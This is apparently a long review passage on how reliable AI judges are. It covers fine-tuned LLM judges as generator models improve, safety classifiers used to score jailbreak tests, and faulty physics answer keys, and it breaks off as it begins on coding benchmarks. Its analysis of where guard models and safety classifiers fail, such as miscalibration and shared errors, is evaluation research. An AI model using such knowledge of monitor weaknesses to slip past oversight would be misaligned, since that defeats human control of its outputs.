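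Testing such a judge takes two runs per pair, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first (or second). In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore look perfectly stable and still be deciding largely by position. *Consistent accuracy* counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders:

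$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{right on }(Q_i,R_{1},R_{2})\ \text{and right on }(Q_i,R_{2},R_{1})\big]$$

The figures below from Singh and colleagues are all consistent accuracies. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0% on this measure, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%, so 50% is much better than guessing.

### Weak and strong answers

Singh and colleagues treat the judge's input as a draw from a distribution of questions $\mathcal{Q}$ and a distribution of responses $\mathcal{R}$:

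$$\mathcal{X}=\mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{R}$$

Researchers can then change the responses while keeping the source of questions fixed, or the reverse. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style problems with known answers. Each generator (a model that writes answers) attempted every problem 20 times, and the generators fell into two groups. The weak generators, which included Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models, were right 17–26% of the time, compared with 42–50% for the strong ones, which included Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The weak group represents the models available when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represents later models.

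The researchers built judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They trained each judge on about 70,000 pairs, all from weak generators or all from strong ones, and then tested it on about 2,500 pairs of each kind. They never gave a judge answers from its own base model, which kept self-preference out of the results.

$A_e(J_t)$ is the accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type $t$ and tested on answers of type $e$, where each type is either weak ($w$) or strong ($s$). Four differences between these accuracies describe how well a judge holds up over time. The last column gives their values for Mistral-24B with the combined recipe.

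| Measure | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | An old judge on new answers and on old ones | $A_s(J_w)-A_w(J_w)$ | 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A new judge and an old one, both on new answers | $A_s(J_s)-A_s(J_w)$ | 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9 |
| BackCompatibility | A new judge and an old one, both on old answers | $A_w(J_s)-A_w(J_w)$ | 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 |
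| CompatibilityShift | A new judge on old answers and on new ones | $A_w(J_s)-A_s(J_s)$ | 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6 |

These are the accuracies on problems that the judges had not trained on:

| Base model | Recipe | Weak-trained judge, weak answers | Weak-trained judge, strong answers | Strong-trained judge, weak answers | Strong-trained judge, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
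| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine weak-trained judges did worse on strong answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 3 points, so the smaller drops are weak evidence individually. The fact that all nine did worse is more convincing, although they come from only three base models.

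Retraining on strong answers helped every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gains were at most 2 points with SFT and at least 4 with DPO or the combined recipe. The raw scores for mathematics show no clear effect of judge size. DPO gains were 7.0 and 4.3 points for the two smaller models and 4.4 for the large one, although Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more under DPO. They also attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B, but in their raw scores it belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.

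The strong-trained judges also graded old answers well. On average they were about 1 point worse than the judges trained on old answers, and three of the nine were better. A developer who retrains a judge can probably use it on the old models too, though it may still rank closely matched models differently.

An outdated judge is also better than an untrained one. When grading strong answers, judges trained on weak answers beat their own base models by 6 to 28 points, so most of what they had learned carried over.

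The researchers repeated the experiment with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. Weak-trained judges again always did worse on strong answers, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining always helped, by 1.3 to 4.4 points, but both effects were smaller than before. Singh and colleagues suggest that response shift does less damage when questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning. That seems plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

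### Harder mistakes or unfamiliar answers?

FutureProof compares accuracy on two different test sets, so it can't show whether outdated training data caused a drop. The base models, which had no judge training, also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points that the weak-trained judges lost. However, the base models started from much lower accuracies, so equal drops may not mean equal difficulty.

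Like the olympiad results described earlier, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. The researchers prompted 15 general models, without fine-tuning them, to accept or reject single solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and carry it consistently through an otherwise orderly solution.

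That 51-point fall is far larger than any in the shelf-life study, and the test format probably explains much of the difference. The models Zhou and colleagues tested were also slightly more willing to accept *correct* solutions from strong generators, which suggests general leniency towards polished work. Such leniency affects the verdict when a judge has to accept or reject one solution, but it largely cancels out when both answers in a pair come from the same strong generator, as they did for Singh and colleagues.

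The pairs from strong generators probably involve harder problems, too. A pair needs one right and one wrong solution from the same generator, so a problem that a strong generator always solves produces no pair. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. Judges often work out their own solution and compare, and on hard problems 39% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

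RefreshAdvantage avoids these difficulties by keeping the test pairs fixed. The old and new judges grade the same strong answers and have the same base model, training recipe and number of training steps. Hard mistakes are equally hard for both, so the new judge's lead must come from its training answers. In mathematics, that lead was positive for all nine judges and averaged 4.1 points.

The match between training and test answers matters. If strong generators' answers were simply better training material, whatever the judge had to grade later, strong-trained judges would also beat weak-trained ones on weak answers, but in mathematics six of the nine did worse. Eight of the nine were also more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones, even though the base models had been less accurate on the strong ones. On MMLU-Pro, the strong-trained judges were 0.7 points better on weak answers on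 average, so perhaps a quarter of the 2.7 points they gained on strong answers reflects better training material in general.

If a mismatch lowers performance by the same number of points in both directions, it would account for about 2.6 points of the weak-trained judges' average drop in mathematics, and harder test pairs would account for the other 1.0. The base models' results suggest that difficulty accounts for a larger share, so these figures show only that both causes probably contribute.

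Two features of the study's design limit how well its results apply to real use. Both answers in each pair came from the same generator, so a judge's accuracy could not depend on recognising a model's style. Most real comparisons are between different models, where an outdated judge may favour a style that used to go with correct answers and could therefore do worse than the study found. The strong generators are also far behind the models of late 2026, so the study covers roughly one step of progress, while a judge used for two years would have to grade answers from models several steps newer.

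### Questions the judge has already seen

The researchers also tested each judge on new answers to its training questions. They compared this with its accuracy on other questions from the same collection, keeping the type of answer the same as in training:

$$\text{QuestionGen}=A_{\text{unseen}}-A_{\text{seen}}$$

In mathematics, 17 of 18 results were negative, and the other was a gain of 0.6 points. The average loss on unseen questions was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for the strong-trained Mistral-24B with the combined recipe. The untrained base models did about equally well on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones were not harder. In the comparison of weak and strong answers, by contrast, the base models' results pointed to a difference in difficulty.

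Singh and colleagues conclude that judges don't fully generalise to new questions. The unseen questions came from the same collection, however, so the result looks more like an effect of memory than of the kind of question shift described earlier for summaries and news articles. During training, a judge sees a correct solution to each question and may later recognise the right final answer without checking the reasoning. The study did not test this, but it would explain why the most accurate judges, which had probably absorbed the most from their training data, tended to lose the most.

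A test set that reuses training questions makes a judge look better than it is, even if every answer is new. Labs often run each new model on the same prompts, so a fine-tuned judge keeps this advantage until somebody changes the prompts.

### What continued training fixed

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generation of models is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old one. They took the three DPO judges trained on weak answers, which had already made three passes through that data, and trained them for one pass on the strong answers.

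This worked fairly well for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on strong answers rose from 33.9% to 37.2%, about halfway to the 40.9% of the judge trained on strong answers from the start, and its accuracy on weak answers improved slightly. The other two models benefited little. Mistral-24B gained 0.7 points on strong answers and lost 1.7 on weak ones, while Ministral-8B gained nothing on strong answers and lost 1.1 on weak ones.

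Singh and colleagues describe the result more favourably, writing that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. In raw scores, however, all three updated judges remain 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the strong-trained ones on strong answers. FutureProof, the gap between an updated judge's accuracy on strong and weak answers, does come close to zero for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but mostly because the higher of the two accuracies falls.

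The extra training raised accuracy on strong answers to familiar questions by 3.0 points for Ministral-8B and 3.3 for Mistral-24B, but nearly all of that gain disappeared on unseen questions. The judges made only one pass through the new data, and three might have worked better. When training kept them less close to the starting model, both judges ended up worse on strong answers than before the update. On this evidence, a developer who updates a judge should compare it with a freshly trained one on new questions before relying on it.

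None of the three recipes used reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train judges. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge of images and text trained by SFT did much worse on a held-out benchmark, while one trained by reinforcement learning did not. The benchmark presented familiar tasks in a new format, so the result doesn't show how well either judge would grade answers from newer models.

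### Judge or classifier?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a general model into a *task-specific classifier*, which has learned to sort one kind of example and lost the ability to follow other instructions. They ran four published judges on each other's tests. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J can choose between two answers, while Prometheus was trained only to grade one answer at a time.

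| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between two answers | 24.6% | 29.0% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

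The worst failures came from changing the format. Prometheus did better than GPT-4 at the grading it had trained for and very badly when asked to choose between two answers. Changing only the dataset did less harm, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. (GPT-4 also supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which gives it an advantage there.)

To test whether fine-tuned judges act as classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can't write explanations, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, close to JudgeLM's 82.4%. Its verdicts also agreed much more with larger judges trained on the same data (an F1 score of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4 (65). So a language model's general abilities seem to have added little to these verdicts. Changing the published judges' instructions also had little effect. When the researchers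 asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before deciding, both kept their old output format.

These judges also relied heavily on surface cues. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished, they picked the correct answer 17% to 47% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

The shelf-life results support only part of this argument. The gap between seen and unseen questions is consistent with a judge that has overfitted its data. But a classifier that had learned only the quirks of weak generators' answers would not beat its base model by up to 28 points on answers from strong generators. Singh and colleagues never changed the format, and Huang and colleagues never separated old answers from new ones, so the two studies mostly describe different risks. Huang's judges are from 2023, but more recent work gives similar advice. *Evaluating the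 Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) recommends using specialised judges only within their specialisation, and *JudgePanel* (2026) finds that specialised judges don't consistently beat general models, even at 70 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues still see a use for fine-tuned judges as a cheap first stage. They measured the judge's confidence in each word of its verdict, subtracted the same measure for its base model, and sent the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7 to 77.5, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. The method depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, but the reward models described earlier were overconfident on mildly unfamiliar answers.

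### Large general models without fine-tuning

Since GPT-4, prompted judges have become much better at checking whether an answer is right, but barely better at predicting which answer people will like. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 of them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 67% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, chose it in 96%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 judges agreed with the labels 79% to 85% of the time. Judges may have improved little on this task because people disagree with each other.

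Much of the gain in checking comes from reasoning before the verdict. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that GPT-5.6 was right on 84.4% of JudgeBench pairs without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% with reasoning. Reasoning made a larger difference for Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, raising its accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%. These figures are averages over the two answer orders, except for the 84.0%, which comes from a single order. Both measures are more lenient than consistent accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Singh's.

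Subramanian also tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. On their own, they scored 67% to 85% on JudgeBench. With a short reference answer from GPT-5.6 for each question, eleven of them scored 90% to 93%, about as well as the large models with reasoning. This fits the idea that judges do better on seen questions because they have memorized the answers. A reference answer helps only when the question has one short answer that some available model can find. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts are more open-ended, reference answers lowered the accuracy of the four strongest decision models.

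A large prompted judge has no fine-tuning data to become outdated, but its weights are as fixed as a fine-tuned judge's. Neither study shows that using one solves the problem of outdated judges, because both used benchmarks from 2025 or earlier, so their newest judges were grading answers from older models. Grading older models was the easier direction in the shelf-life study, and some of the benchmark questions may also have been in the judges' training data. Zhou and colleagues, who varied the generator, found that a stronger judge helped least when the generator was strong. In that case, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier judge on answers from models newer than itself.

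## Safety classifiers grading responses to adversarial prompts

The judges in the last section mostly compared two answers. A *safety classifier* usually reads a single response, along with the request behind it, and decides whether the response is harmful. Companies use these classifiers as *guard models*, which block harmful requests or responses in a live product. Researchers also use them to score safety tests. They send a model harmful requests, often as *adversarial prompts* (requests reworked to get past its refusals), and report a *success rate*, the share of requests for which the classifier flagged a response. Testers can't read most of the responses themselves, so the published rate includes the classifier's mistakes.

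### The usual validation

Developers normally compare a classifier's verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) did this with 596 responses from the validation data of HarmBench, a widely used safety test. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses (its *recall*), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its *precision*).

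General models can also do well on such checks. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude judged 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Its verdicts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86) with the labels of a person who had not seen Claude's verdicts.

### An audit of four classifiers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers argue that the usual validation ignores three shifts that occur in safety tests. The prompting method changes, the responding model changes, and so does the kind of harm. The last is a question shift, while the first two mainly change the responses. Their audit had four steps:

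1. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five prompting methods, one of which left the request unchanged.
2. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and the researchers kept only those it flagged.
3. People labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Anything from 3 upwards counted as harmful.
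4. Four other classifiers judged the same responses: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

The human labellers considered 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful (22%), so almost four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms. The paper swaps its percentages and prints 78% for the harmful responses.

The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and method, so guessing would score 50%. Many of the accuracies were close to that. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unchanged requests and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. The difficulty of judging each method's responses varied by model, so a developer can't assume that a classifier validated on one model and one method will be as accurate on others.

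*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges' accuracy varied with the kind of harm. They were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

A badly placed threshold could explain low accuracy. If a classifier scores harmful responses at around 0.4 and harmless ones at around 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 misses every harmful response, but a threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups. The researchers tested for this with the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's areas ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the prompting methods.

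At an AUROC of 0.5, with completely overlapping scores for harmful and harmless responses, a strict threshold might flag 20% of each and a lenient one 80% of each. Accuracy on a balanced set is 50% either way. Moving the threshold changes how many responses the classifier flags, but it doesn't make the flags more informative.

### Only flagged responses had labels

The filter in step 2 saved a lot of labelling, because most responses in such tests are plain refusals. But it also removed the easy cases, and the harmless responses it kept were ones that one classifier had already misclassified. Other classifiers with similar weaknesses will tend to get those wrong too.

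Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. Classifier A flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so it is right 90% of the time. Classifier B is also right 90% of the time and makes many of the same mistakes. Among the 180 responses that A flags, B flags 84 of the harmful ones and 66 of the harmless ones, so it is right on only 84 + 24 = 108 of the 180, or 60%.

Something like this probably accounts for much of the audit's result. Unchanged requests were among the hardest cases for Llama 3.1 8B, so text distorted by adversarial prompts can't be the main cause for that model. Classifiers have also done much better on unfiltered responses to adversarial prompts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on HarmBench's validation data, which include such responses. WildGuard, one of the stronger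 ones, had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 80 and 94.5 on responses from ten models. Those ten models are older than the ones in the audit, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, had people label 500 responses, whether or not the judge had flagged them. The judge's labels matched theirs on 91% of the responses, and 43 of its 46 errors were false alarms. Of the responses it flagged, 81% were harmful, so checking only flagged responses doesn't always make a judge look as bad as it did in StrongREJECT.

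The audit's accuracies therefore measure how well four classifiers can correct the flags of a fifth, StrongREJECT, which is harder than sorting all responses. A sample of those flags is still the right one for measuring StrongREJECT's precision, but it excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. Such misses may be common on unfamiliar text, since *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes to responses could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points without changing how harmful the responses were.

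Unfiltered samples have a similar problem if they don't resemble the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated evaluator on 859 labelled responses to adversarial prompts. The evaluator flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of all responses to adversarial prompts. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower there, because if it had still flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses, the harmful ones could only have raised the total above that. Perhaps more of the benchmark responses were plain refusals.

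### One flag out of many attempts

Many safety tests allow several attempts per request and count a success if the classifier flags any of the responses. This is best-of-N again, because every extra attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $K$ harmless responses is

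$$1-(1-f)^K$$

With $f$ at 2%, this is 2% for one attempt and 64% for 50.

The table compares two invented prompting methods. The classifier is a good one, which flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | 1 | 50 |
| Responses that are harmful | 40% | 0.2% |
| Reported success rate (at least one flag) | 37% | 67% |
| Precision of the flags | 97% | 8% |
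| Reported rate × precision | 36% | 6% |
| True success rate (at least one harmful response) | 40% | 10% |

B's reported rate is far higher than A's, although A works four times as often. Multiplying each rate by precision puts A ahead. The audit found a similar reversal in real data, where the method with the highest reported success rate in one comparison had the lowest after the correction. That method can make thousands of attempts per request.

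The correction is still rough. Both corrected rates in the table are too low because precision ignores harmful responses that the classifier missed. For B, the correction also assumes that each successful request has only one flagged response, but some have several, any of which could be harmful. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are right and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 30% chance of a real success and five give 83%. Independence is doubtful, though, because some requests may produce only false alarms.

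Precision also depends on how often the model really does comply. The classifier in the table has the same error rates for both methods, yet its precision is 97% for one and 8% for the other. Testers therefore need labels for each combination of model and method, and a single precision figure from the classifier's documentation won't do. (More general corrections come later.)

A judge's error rates can also vary between the models it grades. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models that both comply 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected success rates based on its labels are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. A developer who checked only the judge's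 overall accuracy would see no problem and wrongly conclude that the first model was safer.

### When all the classifiers agree

Asking several classifiers and trusting them when they agree seems like an obvious safeguard. The audit measured agreement with a concordance score. If a share $p$ of the classifiers calls a response harmful, the score is

$$S = 1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four classifiers, a unanimous verdict scores 1 for agreement, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. The researchers averaged this score over the responses to each request and found no reliable relation between it and the classifiers' accuracy. For several requests, the classifiers were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averages of the classifiers' own scores also showed no clear correlation with the human ratings.

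Another test in the audit shows how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Three of the classifiers were 51%, 54% and 59% accurate overall, but only 23%, 17% and 30% accurate on responses that all the other classifiers got wrong. If the errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed the same. The filter probably adds to this overlap, because it collects harmless responses that look harmful to classifiers in general.

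But judges share errors in unfiltered data too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The researchers estimate that the nine carried as much information as about two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges of answer pairs were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Agreement among classifiers is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

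### Keeping the requests that are easier to judge

The researchers also built an easier test, ReliableBench. They ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the classifiers judged the responses and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption.

ReliableBench makes success rates somewhat more trustworthy, but 30% of the verdicts are still wrong, and it leaves out 59 of the 100 requests. The omitted requests are those whose responses are hardest for the classifiers to judge, and they could easily include subtle harms a developer would want to know about. A model could improve on ReliableBench while getting worse on the requests it omits.

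Some of the gain is probably also luck. Each request had only about 66 labelled responses on average, and the researchers used the same labels to choose the 41 requests and to measure the improvement. Requests on which the classifiers did well by chance were more likely to be chosen, and the classifiers' accuracy on those requests would tend to fall with new responses. The researchers did check that the chosen requests were easier across different models and methods, but a fresh set of labels would be a better test.

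### Compliance and real harm

The labels in the audit record whether the model complied. Labellers did not have to check whether the content would work, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model refuses, but it means even a corrected success rate can overstate the danger.

The labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful, so labelling mistakes can't explain accuracies near 50%. Differences in definition could explain part of the gap, since each classifier has its own definition of what to flag. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted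 with the one they had learned. Giving a classifier the audit's definition might therefore not have helped much.

Maple and colleagues' evaluator gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns an act can still be a violation if it explains how to do it. Keeping both scores lets a reader see how much each kind of failure contributes to a success rate. But human reviewers agreed less on the separate scores than on the final verdict. On 40 responses that nine reviewers all labelled, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict, 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for practical help.

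### How far to trust a guard model's confidence

If a guard model's confidence were reliable, a company could let it handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. Liu and colleagues tested how reliable that confidence is on 12 public datasets. On the four with labelled responses, the average expected calibration error ranged from 11.4 points for the best guard model to 28.0 for the worst. Several guard models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

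Reliability also depended on which model wrote the response. The table lists five of the nine guard models, with each one's lowest and highest results across the ten models that wrote HarmBench's validation responses.

| Guard model | F1 score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0–91.2 | 17.1–36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 31.2–89.3 | 22.2–40.8 |
| HarmBench's Llama-based classifier | 70.6–100.0 | 6.4–26.7 |
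| MD-Judge | 55.6–92.6 | 14.4–26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0–94.5 | 9.2–37.3 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on responses from a single model generalise less well. HarmBench's classifiers and WildGuard were trained on more varied responses, and their F1 scores do fall less. But the original Llama Guard, which was trained on responses from Llama models, had its lowest F1 score on Llama 2's responses, as did almost all the other guard models. This may be because Llama 2 produced few harmful responses, since F1 falls when harmful cases are rare even if the error rates don't change. The calibration errors are better evidence of response shift, although some of the ten subsets were probably small.

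Miscalibration can also mean underconfidence. When WildGuard classified the adversarial prompts themselves, it had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9 points. That F1 score implies that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of the 35 points. The rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

One experiment points to a possible cause of false alarms in safety tests. The researchers replaced the model's response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank response a 63% probability of being safe when the request was harmless, but only 16% when the request was harmful. Its score evidently depended on the request as well as the response. This helps in ordinary conversations, because harmful responses mostly follow harmful requests. In a safety test every request is harmful,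 so the request no longer helps separate good responses from bad ones and pushes the classifier towards flagging all of them.

Simple corrections helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its verdicts. With a constant fitted on one small dataset, it reduced the average calibration error on responses by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guard models. It raised the error from 11.4 to 14.5 for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

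Newer guard models can be better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents one with an average calibration error of 8.75 points, but finds that confidence is still less reliable in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which are among the most accurate guards. Developers can also train a second model to predict whether the guard is right. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best such predictor was still off by about 20 points on unfamiliar datasets, but all of the predictors were good at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be right. A company could therefore use the ranking to decide which verdicts people should check first, but it shouldn't read a predicted 90% as a one-in-ten chance of error.

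## Grading research results that have no answer key

A person can usually label a chatbot's response as harmful or harmless within minutes. A new result in physics or mathematics is much harder to label, because often nobody knows the right answer yet and the few people who could work it out may need days. Benchmark builders avoid this problem by preparing answers or tests in advance and checking the system's output against them. When AI systems were much weaker than the experts who wrote the answers, a mismatch usually meant that the system was wrong, but with the strongest models the error is now often in the answer key.

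### Answer keys with mistakes in them

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and code tools, at first seemed to get several wrong. The specialists then re-examined their own solutions and found subtle errors. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

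The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and a judge that had to recognise them all would have made mistakes. Instead, the questions gave values for the quantities in the formula, along with some irrelevant ones, and asked for numbers that are hard to guess. An automated check after the final runs still found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading key now allows for the conventions the models chose.

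Disagreements prompted these corrections, so a wrong key would go unnoticed if an answer matched it. The numbers are so specific that a match by coincidence is very unlikely. A shared mistake is more plausible, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics papers, adds that agreement on a number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid.

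Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. On four of their six benchmarks, physicists reviewed the questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model. They put each rejection down to the benchmark, the grader or the model:

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer, faulty grading | Model wrong |
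|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections were caused by the model's mistakes. Many of the faulty questions left out information needed to determine the answer. In a similar case from a fifth benchmark, CritPt, a missing convention could change the answer by a factor of four. The faulty grading came mostly from fixed rules for comparing formulas. In one PHYBench question, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$. The model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$, which is equal, and got no credit.

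The physicists reviewed only questions that a very strong model had failed every time. Faulty questions are more common in that group, much as false alarms were more common among the flagged responses in the safety audit, so the figure of 12 in 250 doesn't mean that 95% of all rejections are mistaken. On these four benchmarks, the physicists also didn't review questions on which the graders had accepted an answer, so the audit can't measure how often the graders accepted wrong answers.

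Faulty grading can also put models in the wrong order. After the corrections to PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 46.5% to 89.9%, Claude Fable 5's from 39.5% to 87.6%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 26.5% to 90.2%. Under the old rules, these three nearly equal models were spread over 20 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol came last despite having the highest corrected score, perhaps because it tended to write its formulas differently from the reference answers. Dropping the 13 faulty questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by only about 4 points.

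For the corrected scores, the researchers used a language model to compare each answer with the reference. This is a much narrower task than judging physics and probably gets little harder as the physics gets newer, but it still needs a correct reference. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the auditors derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 questions. Against the auditors' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they had reviewed, before they repaired any. The researchers attribute most of that gap to differences in evaluation, but they couldn't trace it to particular mistakes without the official answers and verdicts.

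### Tests that reject working code

Software seems easier to grade, because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. A model changes the code, and the grader runs tests taken from the original human fix. Three software developers reviewed each problem beforehand to make sure the description was clear and the tests were fair.

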